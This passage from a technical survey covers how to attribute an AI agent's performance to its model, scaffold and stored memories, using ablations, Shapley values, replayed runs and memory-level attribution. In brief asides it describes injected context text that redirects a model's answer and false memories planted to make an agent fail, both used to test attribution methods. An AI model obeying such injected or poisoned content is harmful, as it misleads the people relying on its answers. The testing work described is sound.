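| Raw tools added | 40.8 | +3.8 | 45.6 | +4.3 |
| Capability layer added | 44.2 | +3.4 | 48.8 | +3.2 |
| Text memory added | 44.9 | +0.7 | 49.1 | +0.3 |
| Image memory added | 47.1 | +2.2 | 52.5 | +3.4 |

(The paper's text gives +3.1 and +4.5 for the last step, which does not match the scores.) This memory keeps intermediate results while the agent works on one question, so it is not learned state, but a ladder for learned state would have the same problem.

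The steps always add up to the total, but they aren't fixed shares of the credit, because each step depends on which components were added before it. The first component is credited only with the gain it produces alone, and the last with the full drop that removing it would cause, including all its interactions. In the company's example, a ladder that starts with the model gives memory 20 points, and one that starts with memory gives it 5. In the table, image memory comes last, so its step is the drop from removing it, while the step for raw tools is their gain alone.

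On general questions about images, adding raw tools lowered the 8B model's score from 58.0 to 52.4, and adding the later components then raised it to 59.8. When components are added one at a time like this, the tools count as a loss of 5.6 points and the later components as a gain of 7.4, although the later components could hardly have helped without the tools.

Some components cannot work until others are added. Without tools, a layer that presents tool outputs has nothing to present, and the memory would have few results to store. Similarly, learned state such as notes cannot change the score without software to retrieve it. A Shapley calculation would split the joint gain from the learned state and the software equally, but that split is only a convention. If one component cannot work without the other, a single figure for the two together is clearer.

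### Removing components one at a time

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver*, studied an agent that learns from its failures on simulated customer-service tasks. It saves lessons in two stores, a memory of failures and recoveries and a graph of workflow steps. A set of written rules, the Evolution-SOP, governs what it saves. Using GPT-5.2, the researchers disabled each store in turn and, in a separate variant, replaced the rules with a generic procedure.

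| Configuration | Tasks solved (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.1 | |
| Generic rules for saving lessons | 73.4 | 9.7 |
| No memory | 77.3 | 5.8 |
| No workflow graph | 79.5 | 3.6 |

The losses add up to 19.1 points, but the full system gained 25.7 points over GPT-5.2 alone, which solved 57.4% of the tasks. This gap would suggest that the components overlap, as in the example of two substitutes.

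But the full system could also try each task up to three times and reflect on its failures in between, and none of the ablations removed that ability. Reflexion, an older method that saves no lessons for later tasks, scored 73.0% with the same model and number of attempts. Against that baseline, the saved lessons added only 10.1 points. The losses from the three ablations add up to almost twice that, which suggests that the components depend on one another. The ablations therefore support opposite conclusions depending on the baseline.

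The second reading fits how the system works. With generic rules, the agent scored barely more than Reflexion, so the two stores added almost nothing without good rules for filling them. The rules also have no effect without a store to fill. Removing either the rules or the stores therefore takes away most of the same gain.

Du and colleagues describe the memory and the graph as complementary because removing either one lowers the score. This shows that neither fully replaces the other, but not whether they interact. Measuring the interaction would require a run with both removed, which is missing. If we use Reflexion's score in place of that run, the interaction is 83.1 − 77.3 − 79.5 + 73.0 = −0.7, and the two stores contribute almost independently, with about 6 points from the memory and 4 from the graph. Reflexion is a separate system, though, so this is only an estimate.

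### Does a scaffold matter more to a weaker model?

In *GAMMA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured an interaction between a model and its scaffold in simulated robot tasks that require memory, such as recalling which container hides a cube. One agent writes notes about what the camera shows, and another reads the notes and chooses the next step. The scaffold checks the agents' claims against the images before the claims take effect. The researchers trained the agents from base models of 0.8 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tested each size with and without the checks.

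| Agents' base model | No checks (%) | With checks (%) | Effect of checks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 32.3 | 57.4 | +25.1 |
| 9B | 51.2 | 66.0 | +14.8 |
| Effect of larger model (points) | +18.9 | +8.6 | |

The interaction between the checks and the larger model is −10.3 points. The Shapley values are about 20 points for the checks and 14 for the larger model. Liu and colleagues explain that a smaller model makes more errors, which gives the checks more to correct.

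That explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed more than the model. On three of the 16 tasks, the small and larger agents used different programs to extract evidence from the images. On the other 13, the checks raised the small agents' scores by 17.8 points. The larger agents gained 17.2 points on those tasks, based on an average of the published scores, so the interaction nearly disappears. Most of it came from the three tasks with different programs, where the checks raised the small agents from 21% to 78%. The small agents' scores without checks seem to come from a single run of 30 episodes per task, so a real interaction of a few points is still possible.

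Their other ablation shows when the loss from removing a component can be read as its share of the credit. At 9B, the researchers switched off three types of check one at a time. Performance fell 3.3 points without the check that holds back unconfirmed claims, 10.9 without the one that rejects false or duplicate claims, and 1.0 without the one that corrects object positions. These losses total 15.2 points, close to the 14.8 lost with all the checks off. The checks had little opportunity to interact because they mostly helped with different tasks. For example, holding back claims mattered for counting button presses, and rejecting them mattered for tracing routes.

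### The cost of testing every combination

If each of k components can be either old or new, there are 2^k configurations. Three components, such as model, scaffold and learned state, have eight configurations, five have 32, and 14 have 16,384. Each configuration needs repeated attempts at many tasks, so testing eight configurations on 100 tasks with five attempts each would take 4,000 runs. Jarmak concludes that a sequence of one-component comparisons is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim, and that testing every configuration is an option when the budget allows.

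Sampling only some of the possible orders reduces the number of configurations to test. Each order passes through k + 1 configurations from the old system to the new one, and all orders share the first and last, so M sampled orders need at most 2 + M(k − 1) configurations. Jansma tested this on a climate model with 14 factors, such as carbon dioxide and methane, whose exact Shapley values were known from all 16,384 runs. Sampling 25 orders typically took 292 runs. The largest error for any factor was typically 4.8 on a total effect of 141, which was accurate enough to identify carbon dioxide (127) as the main cause but too imprecise for most of the smaller factors. The sampled shares add up exactly to the total however few orders are sampled, so a correct total does not show that the individual shares are accurate.

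Sampling loses the interaction terms, so a developer could learn that memory's share is 12.5 points but not whether memory works only with the new model. An agent's scores, unlike this climate model's, also vary between identical runs, and this variation adds noise to the shares without biasing them.

Pairing each order with its reverse makes sampling more efficient, because a component that comes early in one order comes late in the other. In Jansma's test, 50 orders paired this way took 546 runs and cut the typical largest error to 0.5.

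Fractional designs instead run only a fixed subset of the full grid. *MemTrial* (2026), which studies when portfolio-management agents should trust their memories, estimates the effects of four factors from eight of the 16 configurations. One such design runs only the combinations with an even number of components: none, every pair, and all four. The average score with component A minus the average without it estimates A's effect plus the three-way interaction among the other components. The design also cannot separate the interaction between any two components from the interaction between the other two.

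If the three-way interaction is negligible, the estimate in *MemTrial* equals the Banzhaf value, which weights every combination of the other components equally. The Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value when there are two components, but with more than two, Banzhaf values may not add up to the total gain.

When an agent has a new model, scaffold and learned state, the developer can add them in that order, then in the reverse order, and average each component's gains. This requires running six of the eight possible configurations. If the components interact only in pairs, the averages are the exact Shapley values. If all three also interact as a group, the averages split that term equally between the model and the learned state and give the scaffold none, because the scaffold is never added last. The developer can detect a three-way interaction only by also running the two remaining configurations,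 which are the new scaffold alone and the new model with the learned state in the old scaffold.

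## What can replaying a recorded run with one part changed show?

An experimenter can find where in a run a component mattered by restarting a recorded run partway through and changing one thing. Whole-run ablations and Shapley values don't show this.

### How a replay works

1. The experimenter chooses a step t in a recorded run.
2. Software re-executes the recorded actions before that step in a fresh copy of the environment, or loads a saved copy, and checks the result against the record.
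3. The agent receives the recorded context up to that point.
4. The experimenter changes one element, and the agent continues to the end several times.
5. The agent also continues several times from the same point with nothing changed.

The effect of the change at step t is

P(success | restarted at t with the change) − P(success | restarted at t without it)

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lists five interventions. The experimenter can sample the agent's decision again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the context, or swap the model from a given step onward. Swapping the model tests the base model, and editing the context can test a retrieved memory or an instruction.

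Replay is especially useful for a component that acts several times in one run, such as a scaffold that repeatedly condenses the agent's history during a long task. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) judged individual compressions by continuing from the same environment state with different versions of the history. With a similar protocol, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that compression commonly caused mild extra work, while severe harm was concentrated at a few compressions. Switching compression off for the whole run would have averaged these effects together.

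### Continuing the run or scoring against the record

Another method takes less compute because it never restarts the environment. The experimenter shows the new model each recorded context, scores only its next action, and moves on to the next recorded step as if that action would not have changed the rest of the run.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested that assumption on software issues from SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. She restarted runs 30% and 70% of the way through and continued each with the other model and, as a control, with the original. The table shows how much of the rest of the recorded run each continuation reproduced before taking a different action.

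| Original model → new model | Restart point | Original model continues (%) | New model continues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B → 14B | 30% | 27 | 3 |
| 4B → 14B | 70% | 63 | 34 |
| 14B → 4B | 30% | 74 | 8 |
| 14B → 4B | 70% | 86 | 39 |

When the model was swapped early in a run, 92–97% of the later recorded steps no longer matched the new model's situation. Scoring the next action still shows what the new model would do in a recorded situation, but not whether it would have solved the task.

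The evidence about success itself is thin, because the agents solved only 0–3% of tasks. Three of the 178 continuations that switched to the larger model succeeded, compared with none of the 179 controls. If the switch had no effect, all three successes would still fall among the switched continuations about one time in eight, and two of the three were on the same task.

### Replacing a single action

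Canale and Soulis (2026) used replay in *ReplayRCA* to test whether a model can find and fix another agent's mistake. Worker agents handled refunds, recalls and stock records in a simulated online shop whose state the software can restore exactly. A diagnosing model read a failed run and named one step and one replacement action. The software restored the shop to that step, checked that every earlier result matched the record, and applied the replacement. The original worker then continued the run from there five times. In a placebo condition, the software replayed the worker's own action at the same step, and the worker again continued five times.

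As a placebo, the researchers replayed the worker's own action at a random step. These replays succeeded 27.7% of the time, probably because many of those steps came before the mistake. Without the placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

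One run failed because the e-mail to a customer at step 43 was missing or incomplete. Most diagnosing models rewrote that e-mail, and the worker then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five when the original e-mail was replayed. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and none of the five continuations succeeded. With the placebo at step 42, the worker succeeded three times, presumably because it was free to write the e-mail again.

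The control therefore has to match the change. If the experimenter forces a new action, the control should force the recorded one. If the experimenter changes the model or its memory, the control should let the original agent choose its next action again.

### Why unchanged replays diverge

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and measured where runs with the same setup first differed. The table gives the median position of that first difference in their minimal scaffold.

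| Model | Usual temperature | First different token | First different token at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 5 | 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 9 | 32 |

At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most likely token, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still change the choice. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a fault in the web framework Django, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

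A different token doesn't always lead to a different action. In Gonuguntla's controls, all at temperature 0, about half of the 14B model's continuations repeated every recorded action, but only 4–10% of the 4B model's did. The two models ran in different numerical formats, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the format caused the difference.

The final results of identical runs can vary as much as those of different agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six agent-model pairs 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pair was 0.0107 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, while the six averages spanned only 0.0095. A single changed replay and a single unchanged one could therefore easily differ by chance. (How many repetitions are enough is a question of statistical power.)

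Unchanged replays can also agree with one another when the restored environment is wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 environment states in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it made every copy match the original run.

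The final grade never changed in that test, but the test used a fixed script instead of a language model, so it's unclear how much such errors affect real agents. Still, an experimenter should compare restored copies with the original run as well as with each other.

### What a replay misses

A replay measures a change's effect in situations that the old agent reached, which a new model might have avoided. If the old model misread a file at step 5 and the experimenter swaps models at step 20, the replay tests how well the new model recovers from the mistake, not whether it would have made the same one.

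The recorded history may also influence the new model. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) hypothesizes that a replacement model picks up its predecessor's reasoning patterns and tool habits from the context it inherits. If so, a swap partway through a run would understate the difference between the models. Restarting from step 0 avoids both problems, but it is just an ordinary model swap.

Editing the history can create a situation that no agent would face. If the agent cancelled the wrong order and the experimenter deletes that action from the record, the order is still cancelled, so the history no longer matches the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting before the mistake or changing the history and environment together.

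Some runs cannot be replayed. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) could reconstruct only 70 of 94 selected coding runs, because the others printed values that changed each time. Live websites and other people's mailboxes would be even harder to restore.

### Finding the step where a run failed

Replaying every step takes a lot of compute, so developers often ask a person or a language model to read the record and name the mistake. The 2025 study *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* turned this task into a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs by two systems of cooperating agents running on GPT-4o, each labeled with its earliest decisive error, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Researchers score whether a method names the right agent and whether it names the exact step, which is harder.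 Canale and Soulis describe the step accuracies reported on Who&When as low.

Later work has improved both the methods and the labels. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports better step accuracy on Who&When than methods based on language models, in 79% less time than the fastest of them. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 labels. Its developers inserted one error into each run, so they knew the correct label in advance.

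Some benchmarks, though, reward the shortcut of always naming the last step. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 study in which this was correct 67–96% of the time on existing test sets. In their own replays, restricting GPT-6.1 Sol to the last step cut its gain over the placebo from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

Shen and colleagues measured where runs went wrong and compared the results with the labels. For 47 failed coding runs, they restarted the agent from many steps and estimated its chance of success at each one, using an average of 331 continuations per run. They defined the decisive step as the one with the largest drop in that chance. Four language models then read the same records and named the first mistake in each.

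Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. Of the 162 answers that named a step, 107 chose one where the agent's chance of success did not drop. The two GPT-6 models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measured curves raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model named lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

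The curves are noisy too. With 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step, the measured difference could vary by about 18 points by chance, so some labels may mark real but small drops. The restart test is stronger evidence because real restarts confirmed the advantage of the measured points.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If an agent's chance of success falls from 60% to 20% at step 10 and reaches zero at step 30, the decisive step under that definition is step 30, even though the largest drop is at step 10.

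### Finding the faulty component

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, the Recuris paper, tests whether records can show which component failed. One part of a working memory package was deliberately broken, and a language model was asked to name it. The model saw either the outcome alone, the ordinary transcript, or a structured record that also listed the agent's goals, the skills it received and the software's checks at each step.

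| Evidence | Broken skill found (%) | Broken goal tracking found (%) | Broken skill delivery found (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.0 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Transcript | 61.1 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 |
| Structured record | 72.2 | 83.3 | 38.9 | 64.8 |

Always naming the same component would score 33.3%, barely below the transcript's score. The structured record's 28-point gain over the transcript is more informative than its lead over the outcome alone (64.8% against 13.0%), which exaggerates the record's advantage because an outcome gives almost no information about which part failed.

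The broken skill delivery never appeared in the transcript because a skill that fails to arrive is not recorded there. Anyone trying to explain a change in an agent's score from its conversations alone has the same problem, since a scaffold fault may appear only in the scaffold's own logs.

The test used 27 distinct faults, each judged twice, so the averages are uncertain by up to about 18 points. The developers left out faults in the software's checks because removing those checks didn't change the score on the retail tasks. They inserted every fault themselves, whereas failures in ordinary use may have several causes. They use the model's answer to choose what to repair and don't treat it as proof of cause. Replaying the failed run with only the named component repaired, and comparing it with an unchanged replay, would test that answer.

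## Which stored memory or retrieved document was responsible?

Wiping an agent's whole memory store measures how much its stored experience contributes to its performance, but doesn't show which note made the difference. Finding that out requires testing items individually, and the answer depends on what "responsible" means.

Suppose a customer-service agent tells a customer that a refund takes 14 days and cites the company's policy page. If deleting that page leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting a note the agent had saved changes it, then the note affected the answer even though the agent cited the page. Neither the citation nor the deletion test shows whether the note raises the agent's success over many tasks, since the note could be right for most customers and wrong for this one.

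*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds text that caused the model to make it. The two give different results when a model misreads a sentence, because nothing in the context supports the resulting statement, but deleting the misread sentence changes the answer.

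They also used this difference to catch errors. They gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked it whether the answer followed. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, the model's judgments separated right answers from wrong ones much better than when it was given the whole context. Some of the improvement may come from the shorter text, because cutting the context to its most relevant sentences also improved the model's answers.

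### Deleting one item

The simplest causal test, leave-one-out, removes a single item and runs the task again. If S is the set of items the agent retrieved, the effect of item i is

d(i) = v(S) − v(S without i)

The experimenter has to freeze the retrieved set S before deleting an item from it. If the software searches the store again after the deletion, another item takes the deleted one's place, and the test compares two items instead of measuring the effect of removing one.

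For a written answer, the experimenter can delete an item and compute the probability of the original answer without generating a new one. This takes one pass through the model per item. Testing an agent's actions takes several complete runs per deletion. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes approximations that need less compute, such as substituting a smaller model for the one under study, but finds that the scores become less faithful as the substitute gets smaller.

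### Deleting random subsets

ContextCite estimates all the effects at once.

1. The experimenter divides the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Software draws random subsets of the sources, so that each source has an even chance of staying.
3. For each subset, the software computes the probability p that the model would write its original answer, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). This quantity has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear fit better than p does.
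4. The software fits a linear model that predicts this quantity from which sources were present. The fit penalises weights, so most sources end up with a weight of zero.
5. The weight of each source is its score.

The penalty lets the method use fewer subsets than there are sources, if only a few sources matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the answer depended mainly on two of them. The fit needed 32 subsets, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 deletions.

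Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 subsets, it matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on the model's internal attention. It can't beat leave-one-out at finding the single most influential source, because leave-one-out measures that directly. Any advantage must therefore come from finding influential groups of sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same fit to individual tokens.

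The researchers also hid text in the context that told the model to change its answer, and ContextCite ranked that text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is an easier case than tracing the influence of an agent's notes, which often overlap, because a successful attack is a single strong cause.

When two notes contain the same fact and either is enough for a right answer, leave-one-out scores both at zero, as it does with any two interchangeable components. If we instead test random subsets of the notes, the answer is always right when the first note is present and right half the time when it is absent, so a plain linear fit on success gives each note half the credit.

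### Shapley values over retrieved memories

*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley values to harmful memories that an agent has retrieved. If either of two wrong memories is enough to lower the score by Δ, leave-one-out misses both, but each has a Shapley value of −Δ/2.

MeClear freezes the five memories the agent retrieved for a request and runs leave-one-out as a preliminary check. It then draws 16 random orders, adds the memories one at a time in each, and averages how much the score changes when each memory is added. It flags any memory that lowers the score by more than 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It removes one flagged memory, then two, and so on, starting with the most harmful, and keeps the smallest removal that gives the best verified score. The removed memories stay in the store, because a memory that misleads the agent on one request may help it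 on another.

The test used questions about ten long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. False memories were added, and a case was kept only if the agent's behaviour confirmed the intended fault, as it did for 1,178 of 7,986 proposals. The final test had 745 cases. A case counted as recovered if the agent answered correctly in two trials after the removal.

| Planted fault | Cases | Recovered with leave-one-out (%) | Recovered with MeClear (%) |
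|---|---|---|---|
| One false memory | 375 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Two false memories, either one enough to cause failure | 285 | 6.3 | 68.4 |
| Two memories harmful only together | 85 | about 92 | 91.8 |
| All cases | 745 | 56.8 | 82.3 |

(The 92% follows by subtraction from the other published figures, which don't reconcile exactly.) Almost all of MeClear's advantage comes from the second row. That row includes only cases where either false memory could sustain the failure alone, so leave-one-out was bound to do badly there. When two memories cause a failure only together, deleting either one usually fixes it. MeClear's practical benefit depends on how often real memory stores contain interchangeable errors, which the test wasn't designed to measure.

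The results also don't show that Shapley values in particular are needed. ContextCite recovered 81.5% of cases with 32 random subsets, and its difference from MeClear was within the noise on every measure. ProxySPEX, which also models pairs of memories, recovered fewer cases (77.3%) but identified exactly the planted memories more often (54.2% of cases compared with 47.0%). All three differ from leave-one-out in that they test many combinations of memories.

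Yang and colleagues report these sampling budgets but not the tokens, time or money used. Five memories have only 32 subsets, and 16 random orders plus the leave-one-out check would visit about 28 of them on average. With a few more runs, they could have tested every subset and calculated the Shapley values with no sampling error. Sampling matters more for larger sets, since 20 memories have over a million subsets. With 16 orders, their formal bound only guarantees an error below about 0.8 with 95% confidence, on a scale where the threshold for harm is 0.05.

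MeClear also needs a known answer to grade each run against, so it can diagnose failures on test tasks but usually not on live requests.

### What a deployment log determines

All these methods choose which combinations to test, whereas an agent in use produces a log of whatever it happened to retrieve. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, asks which memories' values such a log can reveal. For each episode, the log records which memories the agent retrieved and how well it did. In its simplest form, the paper's outcome model is

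score in an episode = b + (sum of a(i) over the retrieved memories) + noise

Here b is the expected score with nothing retrieved, and a(i) is the value of memory i, which in this form equals its Shapley value. Fuller versions add terms for pairs and larger groups of memories. The log determines a memory's value if that value is the same in every set of parameters that fits the expected scores equally well.

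Suppose an agent retrieves neither memory A nor memory B in 100 episodes and succeeds in 50% of them, and retrieves both in another 100 and succeeds in 80%. The values of the two memories must add up to 30 points, but A could be worth 30 and B nothing, or A could be worth 50 and B −20. Both splits predict the same scores, so a thousand more episodes of the same kind wouldn't separate them. Standard regression software would still return a number for each memory, often 15 each, without showing that the split was arbitrary.

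Some episodes with A alone would settle this. If the agent succeeds in 75% of them and the values add, A is worth 25 points and B is worth 5. If A and B may interact, the log also needs episodes with B alone.

A log can also fail when the agent never retrieves A and B together. Suppose it retrieves exactly one memory every time, and succeeds in 70% of the episodes with A and 60% of those with B. All three of these explanations fit perfectly:

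| Success with nothing retrieved (%) | Value of A (points) | Value of B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +20 | +10 |
| 65 | +5 | −5 |
| 75 | −5 | −15 |

A is worth 10 points more than B in each row, but you can't tell from the log whether either one helps. This problem arises whenever an agent retrieves a fixed number of memories, k, as is common. Adding s points to every memory's value and subtracting k × s from b leaves every predicted score unchanged. Behnam proves that in this case the log can't determine any memory's value, however long it grows and whatever interactions the model allows.

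This test needs no outcome data. In the simplest model, it uses only the number of episodes, how often the agent retrieved each memory, and how often it retrieved each pair together. Behnam applied it to 14 benchmarks at the retrieval sizes they commonly use, for a total of 55 configurations, and found that no memory's value could be determined in any of them. Every configuration fixed the retrieval size within each group of connected episodes. In twelve of the benchmarks, each question, document or conversation also had its own store. In HotpotQA, for example, each question appears once and has its own set of about ten paragraphs, so the log gives one equation for about ten unknown values.

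The 0 of 55 result is less damaging than it sounds. Several of these benchmarks test reading comprehension, with paragraphs standing in for memories. An agent that decides how many notes to open produces a more varied log. If the additive model holds down to a retrieval size of zero, running the same tasks with memory switched off would also determine b and remove the ambiguity in the table above.

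Even then, the value of some memories would remain undetermined. Some text, such as the start of Claude Code's memory index, is present in every session, so its value can't be separated from the agent's baseline using ordinary logs.

### What it costs to determine more values

Behnam's remedy, LEDGER, changes how the agent retrieves memories. All questions share one store, and the number of memories retrieved varies between three, five and eight. About 40% of them are the memories the agent has retrieved least often among the 20 most similar to the question, and the rest are the most similar memories.

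Varying only the number of memories retrieved is not enough. If the agent always takes the most similar memories, its top three are also in its top five, so the sets never properly separate the memories. The table's results come from a store that pooled the paragraphs of many HotpotQA questions. Behnam measured the share determined on a log with 2,971 memories and 7,200 episodes.

| Retrieval rule | Memories with a determined value (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
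|---|---|---|
| Most similar three, five or eight | 0.1 | |
| LEDGER | 79.7 | −2.6 |
| Random set in 10% of episodes | 0.1 | −3.0 |
| Random set in 30% of episodes | 98.9 | −13.3 |
| Small random changes to the similarity scores | 98.3 | −14.0 |

LEDGER lowered accuracy on a test of 1,600 questions, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 4.2 points for the loss. Behnam had predicted before the experiment that the change would barely reduce accuracy, but withdrew that claim when the larger sample showed a loss. The loss came from questions where ordinary retrieval had already found all the evidence. Accuracy on these questions fell by 6.9 points because LEDGER sometimes pushed some of that evidence out.

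Elsewhere, varying retrieval did not measurably reduce accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on LongMemEval, a set of questions about past chats, though the interval includes zero. It rose by 2.7 points on LoCoMo, where ordinary retrieval found only 24% of the relevant memories, so LEDGER had fewer of them to displace. However, on two LoCoMo conversations, LEDGER determined only 32% of the values, compared with 19% for ordinary retrieval.

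These figures don't include the accuracy lost by pooling separate stores. On LongMemEval, accuracy was 15.7 to 21.0 points lower when all questions shared one store than when each had its own, depending on which model read the memories. An agent that already keeps a single store has nothing to pool, but it also lacks the experiment's other advantage of repeating each of 300 questions 24 times.

A determined value can still be very uncertain. On the HotpotQA log, the agent retrieved each memory about 13 times on average. If it succeeded in about 80% of episodes, the standard error of a value based on 13 retrievals would be at least 11 percentage points. For a store of this size, LEDGER's intervals are more than twice as wide as ordinary ones because they have to cover thousands of memories at once.

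The values are also associations, so a useful memory can look harmful if the agent retrieves it mostly for hard questions, as can happen with skills. Behnam notes that the estimates equal true contributions only under conditions that may not hold when memories are retrieved by relevance. On synthetic logs, which avoid this problem, LEDGER's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true values for the 31 of 40 memories it reported. Averaging the scores of the episodes in which each memory appeared gave 0.72. But using the estimates to choose which 30% of a store to keep led to 5.5 successes in 300 episodes, compared with 7.1 using the simple averages.

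LEDGER treats memories that the agent always retrieves together as one unit and reports only their total. On a smaller HotpotQA log, this grouping reduced 992 memories to 869 units and raised the determined share from 81.5% to 99.2%. The grouping depends only on retrieval history, so it can merge two unrelated notes and leave near-duplicates separate if the agent retrieved them in different episodes.

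### Merged summaries and memories that produce other memories

Deleting an item can also give a misleading result when its content remains elsewhere in the store. In the severance example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the agent based its promise on a summary of two emails. Deleting either email afterwards would leave the summary in place. Deleting the summary would probably prevent the promise but wouldn't show what each email contributed.

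To measure how much one email affected an answer based on a summary of two, the experimenter has to rebuild the summary without that email and ask the question again. The experimenter also rebuilds the summary from both emails as a control, because a language model may word it differently each time. A summary of 50 episodes needs 50 rebuilds that each omit one episode, or a set of rebuilds from random subsets like those in ContextCite.

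This works only if the software has recorded where each memory came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory's source, time, author, supporting evidence and revision history, along with the operation that produced it. It also recommends keeping raw observations distinct from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. Without this record, the experimenter can test the summary but not the episodes it was drawn from.

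A memory can also have most of its effect through other memories. Suppose a note about a project's test setup helps an agent fix a bug, the agent writes a debugging procedure from that experience, and the procedure then helps with ten later tasks. The retrieval log lists only the procedure for those ten tasks, so attribution based on the log misses the note's contribution to them.

*MemQ* (2026) passes credit back along these links. When a memory contributes to a success, the memories that helped create it also get credit, and the amount depends on the number of links between them, not the time elapsed. If each link halved the credit (an invented rate), a success that earned the procedure 1 point would earn the note 0.5 and whatever the note came from 0.25. Across eight benchmarks, the method improved performance on held-out tasks. Its gains over the strongest rival were largest on DSBench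 and AutomationBench and smaller on multiple-choice reasoning.

That is evidence that the credits help an agent choose what to retrieve. It doesn't establish that the procedure depended on the note, since the agent might have worked out the same procedure without it. Testing this requires restoring the store to its state before the note was added, then rerunning the agent on the later tasks without the note. The difference in final score is the note's total effect, including the effect of everything it led to. Deleting the note from the current snapshot measures only its direct effect, which could be zero if the procedure now contains all the useful content.

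### When single items are worth testing

To measure how much learned state contributes to a score, testing the whole store at once takes less compute and is more reliable than testing items individually, because the effects of single items don't add up to the store's effect when notes overlap or depend on one another.

Item-level tests are useful when someone has to act on a particular item. A store with a net effect near zero may contain helpful and harmful notes that cancel out, and wiping it would delete both. If the agent has started doing something unsafe, the developer needs to know which note to remove. A small test set is often enough to find that note, because the developer is testing only one behaviour. MeClear's results suggest starting with leave-one-out, which found most single faults, and testing combinations only if no single deletion restores the right behaviour.

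Suppose 200 agents in a company read the same troubleshooting guide and someone edits it. Wiping one agent's private notes leaves the guide in place, so comparing that agent's performance with and without its notes won't measure the effect of the edit. All 200 agents' monthly scores would rise or fall together, but a new model or scaffold could also cause that. If every agent reads the guide in every session, the company can't estimate its value from the logs either, because they include no sessions without it. To measure the guide's effect or the edit's, the company would have to withhold the guide, or restore its old version, in a random half of the sessions.

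Even that measures only part of the effect if the agents have already copied the guide into their own notes. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several agents share, records where each item came from and which later state it affected. With that record, the company could find the copies and remove them from the same sessions, though it still wouldn't know whether the guide was correct.

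## How many runs does an ablation need?

An ablation compares two scores, but scores usually differ between runs even when the agent hasn't changed. The number of runs needed to tell a real difference from luck depends on how noisy the scores are, how small a difference matters, and whether the claim is about one agent's notes or about a way of learning. Below, a test run is one pass through the whole test set, and a learning run is one complete learning process that starts from an empty memory store.

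### Evaluation noise and run-to-run variance

Suppose an agent takes the same test twice with the same frozen notes and scores 58% and 61%. That difference is evaluation noise. Suppose it then starts again from an empty store, works through the same learning tasks and ends up with different notes. The new notes may really be better or worse than the old ones, and this variation is run-to-run variance. If σ² is the evaluation noise and τ² the run-to-run variance,

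variance of one observed score = σ² + τ²

Zeng and colleagues measured both in 1,030 independent learning runs of seven methods that improve an agent's prompts, skills, memories or scaffold. They repeated each method at least eight times per model and benchmark, and tested each result 8 or 16 times. They estimated σ directly from repeated tests of the same result, and τ² by taking the variance between the results' average scores and subtracting σ²/k, the noise that remains after averaging k tests. For example, if the averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, σ is 4 points and k is 8, then τ² is 9 − 2 = 7, so τ is about 2.6 points.

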